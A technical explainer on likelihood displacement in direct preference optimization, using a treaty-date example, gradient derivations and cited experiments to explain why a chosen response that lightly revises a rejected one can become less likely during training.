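# Why direct preference optimization can make a preferred response less likely when it is a light revision of the rejected one

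## How does DPO learn from a pair, and what is likelihood displacement?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to give answers that better match somebody's preferences. The training data are prompts with two responses each: a chosen response, which a human or an AI judge preferred, and a rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO is still a routine stage of model development. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) both describe a DPO stage, the latter with over 100,000 pairs.

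DPO's training loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to produce the preferred responses. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and several suspect that it comes from pairs whose two responses are nearly alike, such as a faulty answer and a corrected copy of it. Displacement is possible because of the quantity that DPO trains on.

### From token probabilities to the DPO loss

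A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Take "The treaty was signed in 1919 near Paris" as a response to a question about the Treaty of Versailles, and pretend that each word is one token. The model assigns a probability to "The" given the prompt, then to "treaty" given the prompt and "The", and so on up to "Paris". The probability of the whole response is the product of those eight numbers. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take natural logarithms, and the product becomes a sum:

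log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π is the model, x the prompt, y the response and y₁ to yₙ its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response. If each of the eight words had probability 0.5, the response would have a probability of 1 in 256 and a log-probability of about −5.5. Long responses have very low log-probabilities regardless of quality because the sum has more terms.

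Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before DPO. Developers take prompts with good responses and minimize the average of −log π(y | x), which directly raises the probability of each response without comparing it to another. The resulting model is the starting point for DPO, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, π₀, against which DPO measures all later changes. When the fine-tuned model that generated the preference data is not available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The chosen responses can therefore be quite likely before DPO begins, which leaves their probability room to fall. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, plotted the log-probabilities for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B and found that most responses, both chosen and rejected, had high values near zero.

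The DPO loss comes out of the reinforcement learning problem that it replaces. In that problem the model should earn as high a reward r(x, y) as possible, minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from the reference model. The best possible model for a given reward has a known form: it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then divides by a constant Z(x), so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turn this formula around and express the reward through the model:

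r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

They then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the subtraction. For one pair, with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, this leaves

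loss = −log σ(β · m)

m = [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)]

The first bracket is the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, and the second is the same change for the rejected response. Their difference m is the margin. β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarization task, and the Index SLM developers also chose 0.1.

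### Three ways to the same margin

The loss depends only on the difference between the two brackets. The reference model is fixed and both the logarithm and σ are increasing functions, so minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing this difference, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) states in its derivation. The difference can grow in more than one way. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one with −21. The model initially equals its reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. With β = 0.1, all three of the following outcomes reduce the loss to the same value.

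| Outcome | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | −20 to −16 | −21 to −33 | 4 + 12 = 16 | 0.184 |
| Both up | −20 to −2 | −21 to −19 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 0.184 |
| Both down | −20 to −24 | −21 to −41 | −4 + 20 = 16 | 0.184 |

In the last row, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 4 and that of the rejected one falls by 20. The scaled margin is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, and σ(1.6) is 0.832, so the loss is −log 0.832 = 0.184. The loss has improved greatly, even though the model is now e⁴, or about 55, times less likely to produce the chosen response.

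Rafailov and colleagues describe the intuition behind a DPO update as raising the likelihood of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is only one of three possible scenarios, and *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training on corrected translations at Amazon. Each update does push the preferred response up and the rejected one down, but both pushes act on the same parameters, so the downward push can also make the preferred response less likely.

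Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form β · log [π/π₀], because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. The proof assumes a reward for every possible response, but a preference dataset typically contains only two responses per prompt. These two give only the difference between their rewards, so the loss leaves the level of the pair open. That level depends on how the probabilities of all the other responses change.

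Displacement is easy to overlook for the same reason. A common measure of progress is reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. Every row of the table has a positive margin, so it counts as a success. The original DPO code also returns a separate value for each response, β times its change in log-probability, which in the last row would be −0.4 for the chosen response and −2.0 for the rejected one. A developer who plots the chosen response's value separately will see it fall, but the loss curve doesn't show this.

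### The definition of likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its name and a formal definition. Let π_init be the model before preference training and π_fin the model after it, and suppose that the preference loss over the dataset D has gone down. Likelihood displacement occurred if

(1/|D|) · Σ log π_fin(y⁺ | x) < (1/|D|) · Σ log π_init(y⁺ | x)

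where the sums run over all the pairs in D. In words, the mean log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before. Displacement occurred for a single pair if the log-probability of its own chosen response fell. Any fall counts, however small, and a dataset can pass the test on average while many individual pairs fail it. Sizes also need care, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens: a loss of 4 is drastic for an eight-word sentence and slight for a full page.

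The fall in likelihood can be large in practice. When Razin and colleagues trained two small chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses, the mean log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 59.2 for Gemma-2B-IT and by 48.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On another set of pairs, each with one human-labelled refusal and one human-labelled non-refusal, it rose by 54.6 and 24.9, respectively. The second set of runs also used a lower learning rate, so the data may not explain the whole difference, but the change of sign suggests that displacement depends heavily on the data and is not a fixed consequence of the loss. Yang and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also fell on test data.

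The term and its scope vary slightly between papers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for the tendency of both responses' probabilities to approach zero, which is a much stronger condition than a fall in the mean. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls the joint decline "absolute drift" and gives an example from Pythia-410M, a very small model. The definition by Razin and colleagues is the most useful of these because it depends only on the chosen response, and anyone with the two models and the data can check it.

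Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they have a similar meaning, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable. If the chosen response is "The treaty was signed in 1919 near Paris", displacement is benign when the probability goes to "They signed the treaty near Paris in 1919", and catastrophic in the technical sense when it goes to a sentence that gives the year as 1920.

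A fall in the chosen response's likelihood may also be welcome when the model already writes better responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs whose chosen responses deserve 8 and whose rejected responses deserve 6. Making the chosen responses more likely would make this model worse. The preference label only ranks the two responses against each other, not against what the model already produces. A fall is therefore worth investigating, but whether it is harmful depends on the quality of the chosen response and of the responses that replace it.

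### Lightly revised pairs

A lightly revised pair is one whose chosen response is the rejected response with a small part changed. The treaty sentence supplies a running example:

- Rejected: "The treaty was signed in 1918 near Paris"
- Chosen: "The treaty was signed in 1919 near Paris"

"The treaty was signed in" is the shared prefix, the year is the edited span, and "near Paris" is the shared suffix. The suffix is the same text in both responses, but the model computes its probabilities from different preceding words because the year differs.

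Edit distance measures how light the revision is by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Here one token substitution is enough, so the distance is 1, and dividing by the length of eight tokens gives a normalized distance of 0.125. Counted in characters, the distance is still 1, but the sentence has 40 characters, so the normalized distance drops to 0.025. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count characters, while *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a quality measure for preference pairs, counts tokens.

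Such pairs arise wherever somebody corrects a text instead of writing a new one. Translation companies have many of them because professional post-editors correct machine output. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) treats the corrected version as chosen and the raw output as rejected, and Dhaipule and colleagues use the same kind of data. An AI system can also make the corrections. In the method of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the model in training writes a response and a stronger model revises it minimally. In a variant, a model first lists what is wrong with the response and then rewrites it accordingly. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) outlines a DPO loss on the edited span alone, with the shared prefix as part of the prompt, but only as an alternative for future work to compare.

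The one-word treaty correction is an extreme case, and "minimal" revisions in practice can change much more text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared 32,000 revised pairs with pairs in which a judge had chosen the better of two separate responses by the same model. The average edit distance was 1,108 characters for the revised pairs, only 12% lower than the 1,258 for the judged pairs. The two responses had 43% of their distinct tokens in common in the revised pairs and 39% in the judged pairs. Results about AI-revised pairs therefore may not apply to pairs that differ in one word.

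Revised pairs also differ from ordinary ones in who wrote the responses. An on-policy response is sampled from the model being trained, and an off-policy response comes from elsewhere, such as a person, another model or an old dataset. The LLM-jp-4 developers built on-policy pairs by sampling several responses from their own fine-tuned model, scoring them with a judge model, and pairing the highest scorer with the lowest. AI revision often pairs an on-policy rejected response with a chosen response that contains words from another source. In the Amazon data, both responses are off-policy because the raw translations came from older systems. The distinction is not always sharp. For safety training, the Index SLM developers considered human-written refusals as chosen responses, but preferred refusals that their own model produced under a special system prompt and would not readily have produced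 without it.

### Few edits and similar meaning are different things

Many discussions attribute displacement to "similar" pairs without distinguishing similar wording from similar meaning. The sentences in the treaty pair differ by a single edit but contradict each other. "No" and "Never" are close in meaning but share no token. Their raw edit distance is also 1, but their normalized distance is 1.0, the maximum.

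| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Few edits for the length | "Dan got coke out of the cooler" / "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" | "signed in 1918" / "signed in 1919", within the full sentence |
| Most or all of the text differs | "No" / "Never" | a refusal / a compliant answer |

Yang and colleagues found the example about Dan in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and name "semantic similarity" as an important cause of displacement. The two sentences about Dan are similar in both wording and meaning, so the example doesn't show which kind of similarity causes displacement. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, attributes the problem especially to pairs with minimal differences and then cites results for small edit distances. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) classifies both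 the edit distance that Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 and the measure of Razin and colleagues as "model-dependent" similarity, even though edit distance requires no model.

Two responses can also be similar inside the model, a sense of the word that this grouping obscures. *DCRM* treats the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model as a separate kind of distance, since two very different texts can be about equally probable. Razin and colleagues' CHES score compares the internal vectors that the model computes while processing each response.

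Their smallest experiments show why the senses need separate tests. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" during training was from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. But when Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to its opposite, "No", the probability of "Yes" also dropped, from 0.99 to 0.03. Displacement therefore requires neither shared text nor shared meaning. These experiments cannot show whether a small edit makes displacement more likely, because single-token responses have no prefix or suffix to share.

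## Why can a small edit pull the chosen response down along with the rejected one?

DPO pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down by changing the same parameters, so the two pushes interfere when both responses depend on those parameters in similar ways. A light revision creates this similarity because the responses share most of their text. The chosen response becomes less likely if the effect of this overlap is large enough to outweigh its own upward push.

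### One training step on one pair

The gradient of a log-probability is a list with one entry for each parameter of the model. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Let g_w be the gradient for the chosen response and g_l the gradient for the rejected one (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). One step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

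C · (g_w − g_l), with C = η · β · σ(−β · m)

where η is the learning rate and m the margin. C is always positive, so the step adds the chosen gradient and subtracts the rejected one.

To find the effect on a log-probability, multiply each parameter's change by the matching entry of the gradient and add up the products. This kind of sum is called an inner product, and the inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared length. For a small step,

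change in chosen log-probability ≈ C · (|g_w|² − g_w · g_l)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C · (g_w · g_l − |g_l|²)

The chosen response therefore falls when the inner product g_w · g_l is larger than |g_w|². Take a model with only two parameters, and let g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The inner product is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, while |g_w|² is 1 and |g_l|² is 5. With C set to 1, the chosen log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one by 2 − 5 = −3. Both fall, and the margin grows by 2. Other gradients give the same growth in the margin with very different effects on the two responses:

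| g_w | g_l | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived these conditions in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). They named the effect gradient entanglement, meaning that the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. The table's three rows are the only possible patterns. The chosen response cannot become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely, because the margin changes by C · |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative.

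Dividing both sides of the condition by the lengths of the two gradients shows that the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between them is greater than |g_w| / |g_l|. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the rejected gradient must be longer than the chosen one, and it must also point in roughly the same direction. In the example, the cosine is 0.89 and the ratio of lengths is 0.45, so the chosen response becomes less likely. Similarity alone is not enough, because two identical gradients would cancel and leave both probabilities unchanged.

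Yuan and colleagues extend the condition to other losses that compare two responses. DPO weights the two gradients equally, but many of these losses give them different weights, d_w and d_l. The chosen response then becomes less likely when g_w · g_l exceeds (d_w/d_l) · |g_w|². In the example, doubling d_w would be just enough to stop this drop, since 2 × 1 − 2 = 0.

They compared several losses on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries, using the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall on held-out pairs, and the rejected one fell further. Under four losses with an extra term for the chosen response, its log-probability rose consistently. These results fit the condition, but TL;DR is not a collection of light revisions, so entanglement is not limited to small edits.

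### The shared prefix

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. In the treaty pair, the prefix, the edited year and the suffix each contribute part of that gradient.

The prefix tokens are the same in both responses and follow the same text, so they have the same probabilities and gradients. They cancel exactly in g_w − g_l and never affect the margin.

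The prefix that both responses share can still become less likely, because training on the text after it changes parameters that also affect the prefix's probability. The prefix's log-probability changes by the same amount in both responses, so the DPO loss neither encourages nor resists the change. When a lightly revised pair has a long shared prefix, the probability of much of its text can therefore change without affecting the loss.

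Yuan and colleagues work this out for responses that differ only in their last token, in a model where only the final layer can learn. Let a be the summed gradient of the prefix, and b_w and b_l the gradients of the two last tokens. If the model initially spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens that includes both, the chosen response changes by

C · (|h|² + a · (b_w − b_l))

The hidden embedding h is the vector the model computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. The |h|² term comes from the last token, which always becomes more likely. The other term is the effect on the prefix. If it is negative and larger in magnitude than |h|², the whole response becomes less likely even though the corrected token becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues expect this more often with long prefixes because the sum has more terms, though the prefix effect can also be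 positive and make both responses more likely.

### The edited span

The two responses are identical up to the edited position, where one has "1919" and the other has "1918". At that position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between their scores. If the scores could move freely, DPO would raise the score of "1919", lower that of "1918" by the same amount, and leave the others unchanged.

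Let p_w and p_l be the probabilities of the two tokens. A small step then changes the log-probability of the chosen token by C times

1 − p_w + p_l

The 1 is the rise in its own score. The other terms come from the softmax sum, which grows as "1919" gains and shrinks as "1918" loses. Since p_w cannot exceed 1, the result is never negative. If the model gives "1919" a probability of 0.3 and "1918" a probability of 0.6, the chosen token gains 1.3 and the rejected token loses 0.7. (The proof by Yuan and colleagues has this form, while the theorem in their main text has p_w and p_l with the signs swapped. Both versions are non-negative.)

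Razin and colleagues prove a matching result for a model that computes its scores in the usual way, by multiplying the hidden embedding with each token's unembedding. If training on one prompt with single-token responses changes only the unembeddings and leaves the hidden embedding fixed, the probability of the chosen token never decreases during training. A theorem by Yuan and colleagues covers the special case in which M tokens are equally likely at the start. The inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities is then −|h|²/M, and each gradient's squared length is |h|² · (M − 1)/M. Subtracting the inner product from the squared length gives a gain of |h|² for the chosen token, whatever M is.

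Yet the chosen token became less likely in all the single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues, where the hidden embedding could move. Their formula for the change has two parts. The part from the unembeddings, |h|² · (1 − p_w + p_l), always raises the chosen token's probability. The part from the movement of the hidden embedding can lower it, depending on how the tokens' unembeddings lie relative to one another. So when the responses differ by a single token, the chosen token falls because training moves the hidden embedding, on which both tokens' scores depend, and not merely because the two tokens compete.

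### The shared suffix

DPO pushes the probability of "near", the first word of the suffix, up after "1919" and down after "1918". If the model computes almost the same hidden embedding in both contexts, the two pushes nearly cancel.

Suppose the model gives "near" a probability of 0.6 after "1919" in the chosen response and 0.5 after "1918" in the rejected one. Training pushes a token's score with a strength of one minus its probability, so a token that is already likely gets a weaker push. The chosen response pushes the score of "near" up by 0.4, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.5. If both pushes carry over fully to the other context, the net push is −0.1, and "near" becomes less likely after "1919", even though it was more likely there than after "1918".

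Yuan and colleagues prove this for two responses of equal length that differ in one token in the middle. In their toy model, the scores at each position can move freely but are shared by both responses. Following Pal and colleagues, they also assume that at every suffix position, the correct next token is at least as likely in the chosen context as in the rejected one, and every other token is at most as likely. After one training step, the probability of the chosen response's prefix is unchanged, its edited token is more likely, and each suffix token is less likely or unchanged. The total drop across the suffix grows with its length.

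In the example, "near" loses between 0.04 and 0.08 in log-probability, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens. The edited token gains 1.3, so it would take between 17 and 33 such suffix tokens to make the whole response less likely. The treaty sentence has only two, so by this accounting its chosen response would become more likely. A fall would have to come from effects between positions or from movement in the hidden embeddings.

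The argument also depends on how similar the two contexts are. The suffix is most likely to lose probability when they are similar enough for a push in one to affect the other, but different enough to give different predictions. If the hidden embeddings were equal, the two probabilities would be equal too, and the pushes would cancel completely. If the embeddings were very different, the downward push on "near" after "1918" would barely affect "near" after "1919". If only the unembeddings learn, both hidden embeddings have the same length, and "near" has one competitor, then the change for "near" after "1919" is proportional to 0.32 − 0.4ρ, where ρ is the cosine between the embeddings. This change is negative only if ρ is above 0.8.

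The assumption about the suffix is also not always plausible for revised pairs. When a model writes a response and an editor changes one word, the model originally wrote the suffix to follow the rejected text. On average, a model gives its own continuation a higher probability in the original context than in any other. With the numbers reversed, 0.5 after "1919" and 0.6 after "1918", the remaining push is +0.1, and "near" becomes more likely in both contexts. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO instead favors a higher suffix probability after the chosen edit, as does an edit that makes the following text fit better. No experiment here separates these cases, but the inference can be checked by comparing the suffix's log-probability after the chosen edit with its log-probability after the rejected one.

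### A test with GPT-2

To test their account, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, and then trained it with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected one the opposite label. They wrote the responses in four formats:

| Format | Response with the positive label |
|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." |
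| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." |

The chosen response's log-probability rose only with single-token responses. It fell with a short suffix and fell further with a long one, as predicted. The cosine between the two responses' gradients turned negative in the single-token runs, but was positive with a suffix and larger with a longer one. In a pair with both a prefix and a suffix, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical tokens had a cosine close to 1.

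This is good evidence that shared text aligns the gradients and that a longer shared suffix makes the chosen response's likelihood fall further. It is weaker evidence for the exact condition. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen responses became less likely in the short-suffix and long-suffix runs even though g_w · g_l did not exceed |g_w|². They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

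The suffix argument has its own problem with the short format. If fine-tuning had already taught GPT-2 the template, "sentiment" would be nearly certain after either label. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, for example, the push would be only −0.01, and the token's log-probability would hardly change.

Interactions between prompts, which the condition for a single pair does not account for, could explain part of the gap. "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response to a cheerful tweet and the rejected response to a gloomy one, so training on one tweet counteracts training on the other. This conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because the single-token dataset has it too and its chosen responses became more likely.

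### Small differences over many steps

Two consequences of the gradient formulas bear on lightly revised pairs, though both are inferences and not experimental results. The first concerns the speed of training. Compare the example above with a pair whose gradients are much closer together:

| g_w | g_l | Chosen, per step | Rejected, per step | Margin, per step | Fall in chosen per unit of margin |
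|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | −1 | −3 | +2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 0.1) | −0.1 | −0.12 | +0.02 | 5 |

The difference between the gradients is ten times smaller in the lower row. The chosen response's log-probability falls ten times more slowly, but the margin grows a hundred times more slowly because it depends on the square of the difference. If nothing else changed, the second pair would need a hundred steps to gain a margin of 2, and its chosen log-probability would fall by 10, compared with 1 for the first pair.

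The factor σ(−β · m) in C shrinks as the margin m grows. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.45 at a margin of 2, but only 0.17 at a margin of 16. Pairs with clearly different responses reach a large margin early and then have less influence on training, whereas near-identical pairs keep almost their full weight because their margins stay small.

A light revision can thus lose a lot of probability for each unit of margin gained, yet lose little overall in a short run. How much it loses depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Small edits amplify the movement that the two responses share, which can be up or down. Swapping the two gradients in the lower row would make both responses rise, again with little growth in the margin.

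The chosen response can fall in probability only if the rejected response has a longer gradient, and gradients tend to lengthen as a text becomes less likely. For a token with one competitor, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the scores is 0.02 at a probability of 0.9 and 1.62 at a probability of 0.1. Because DPO makes the rejected response less likely, the condition for the chosen response to fall may be easier to meet later in training.

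*Rethinking DPO* describes a related imbalance by differentiating the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability. The result contains a factor of one over that probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probability itself, and the softmax removes most of this growth. The push on a token's score is one minus the token's probability, which never exceeds 1, so the rejected gradient grows but stays bounded.

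A longer rejected gradient is also not enough to make the chosen response less likely if it points in the wrong direction. Once "1919" has nearly all the probability and "1918" almost none, the gradient for "1918" is long, but the gradient for "1919" is close to zero, and so is their inner product. The extra length would have to come from text whose gradients align across the two responses, such as the suffix after the edit. It will rarely come from a difference in token count, because lightly revised responses have nearly the same number of tokens.

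If this reasoning is right, the chosen response's log-probability should rise at first and fall later. There is little evidence for this pattern, though it could be looked for in training curves. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient was generally larger than the chosen one's in their sentiment runs, which is necessary for the chosen log-probability to fall. But in one of their TL;DR runs, both log-probabilities trended upwards, especially towards the end of training.

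### Fine-tuning, model capacity and other training pairs

Researchers have proposed several causes besides similarity. Razin and colleagues review three: supervised fine-tuning before DPO, a model too small to represent the required distinctions, and training on many pairs. Their single-prompt experiments show that none of these is necessary. The chosen token's probability fell even when an 8-billion-parameter model, which has ample capacity, was trained on one pair. It also fell in base models that had skipped fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues also discuss the squeezing effect, which concerns where lost probability goes.

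Fine-tuning on the chosen responses may worsen displacement even if displacement can occur without it. Fine-tuning makes these responses more likely and so tends to shorten their gradients. A shorter g_w makes it easier for the inner product to meet the gradient condition. This link is an inference, but it would explain why displacement seems to follow fine-tuning.

Theory and experiments directly support the number of pairs as a factor. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues derive how training on one prompt affects the probability of another prompt's chosen token. The effect is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which was positive for all the prompts they checked in one set of yes-or-no questions. A second pair can lower the probability of the first prompt's chosen token if the token chosen for one prompt is the token rejected for the other.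 It can also do so without contradicting the first pair. Suppose the second pair trains the model to prefer "Rome" to "Milan", while the first prompt's chosen token is "Paris". If the model currently gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Milan" on the first prompt too, the extra training raises the probability of "Rome" there and lowers that of "Paris".

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared a single update on one pair with a single update on a whole dataset. With one pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and an unrelated response hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. With the whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute the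 difference to semantic correlation, because an update meant for one response also affects similar ones.

Kim and colleagues' one-pair result seems to conflict with the drops in likelihood that Razin and colleagues saw on single prompts. However, Kim and colleagues measured the change after one update, while Razin and colleagues trained for longer and recorded the largest drop along the way. A response could become more likely after the first update and less likely later. The experiments also used different responses, so timing may not explain the disagreement.

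Testing one lightly revised pair in isolation does not show how it will behave in a full dataset. The inner product between its two gradients is only one part of the sum. Every other pair in the batch adds its own terms, and in a collection of similar corrections, many may reinforce or oppose one another.

### The same effect in reinforcement learning

A similar problem appears in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and makes each more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where training makes a correct answer less likely or raises its likelihood by no more than a small amount. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse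 in Agent Search* (2025) examines two badly affected examples from a model that learned to use a search tool. In one, a correct and an incorrect attempt were nearly identical, but each received a single reward for its whole text, so penalizing the incorrect attempt also made tokens it shared with the correct one less likely. In the other, the incorrect attempt was longer and much less likely than the correct one, and its many downward pushes dominated the update. These cases resemble the two requirements for a fall in DPO, aligned gradients and a larger rejected gradient. However, the examples were hand-picked, and GRPO samples new answers as the model changes, whereas ordinary DPO keeps training on the same fixed pairs.

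## Where does the lost probability go, and when does it do harm?

When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it, and the DPO loss does not determine which ones. Kim and colleagues prove this for models that already minimize the loss. If all the responses to a prompt that appear in the training data have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, and the remaining probability is spread over the other responses in any way, the new model also minimizes the loss. Where the probability goes in practice depends on the model's internal vectors and on which responses were already likely.

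### Which tokens gain

The simplest case is one prompt with single-token responses, where the score of each token z is the inner product of the hidden embedding h and that token's unembedding W_z. Razin and colleagues treat h and the unembeddings as numbers that training can change freely, which is a simplification because a real network computes h from its other parameters. DPO then moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's, since this widens the gap between their scores. But every other token's score also depends on h. For any token z other than these two, Razin and colleagues prove that

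rate of change of log π(z | x) ∝ W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻) + c

where c is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose unembeddings align best with the difference, whether or not they resemble the chosen token. The formula is about log-probabilities, so a token that starts with almost no probability can gain a lot on this scale and still be very unlikely.

Unembeddings often encode meaning as directions. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one's unembedding from the other's removes much of what they share. A made-up vocabulary of three tokens illustrates what can remain. The first number of each unembedding is negative for negative words and positive for positive ones, and the second is high for words that are common one-word answers.

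| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Inner product with the difference | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (−2, 2) | 0.6 | 2 | −0.2 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−3, 0) | 0.1 | −3 | −7.2 |
| "Yes" | (2, 2) | 0.3 | 6 | +2.8 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). Its first number is positive because "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves towards "Yes". The last column gives the full rate of change, including the part from the unembeddings, for a hidden embedding of length 1. "No" loses a little, "Never" loses a lot, and "Yes" gains. If "Yes" were the rejected token instead, the difference would be (−4, 0), and both "No" and "Never" would gain.

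To explain the general case, Razin and colleagues split the difference into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. In the example, the parallel part is 0.7 long, and the perpendicular part is 2.1 long and points directly toward "Yes". In three real models, the perpendicular part was longer for every pair of tokens they checked. A large perpendicular part can explain how probability goes to unrelated words, but it could point toward words of any meaning, so its length alone does not predict a shift to the opposite meaning.

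The same reasoning may also apply to the treaty pair, where "1919" is preferred to "1918". If the unembeddings of years lie roughly along a line in order of date, the unembedding of "1919" minus that of "1918" points towards later years, and "1920" would gain more from the movement of h than "1919" does. Training would then move the model away from one wrong year and towards another. Recording the probabilities of neighboring years during training would test this conjecture.

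For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula that also contains inner products between hidden embeddings. They leave open which long responses gain probability, because the signs of the formula's coefficients are hard to predict for an arbitrary response. They do find that a response generally gets an extra push upward if it begins like the chosen one and downward if it begins like the rejected one.

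In a lightly revised pair, the harm probably depends on which part of the chosen response loses probability. If "near" becomes less likely after "1919", other continuations such as "at Versailles" become more likely, and the sentence can still be true. If "1919" becomes less likely, another year becomes more likely, which would make the sentence false. The total log-probability of the chosen response could fall by the same amount in both cases.

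### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested the single-token case on 1,000 prompts from the Persona dataset, each asking the model whether it would say a given statement about ends justifying means. They first fine-tuned each model for one pass over these prompts, using a random negative or hesitant word as the label for statements that endorsed the idea that the ends justify the means and a random affirmative word for the rest. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

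| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
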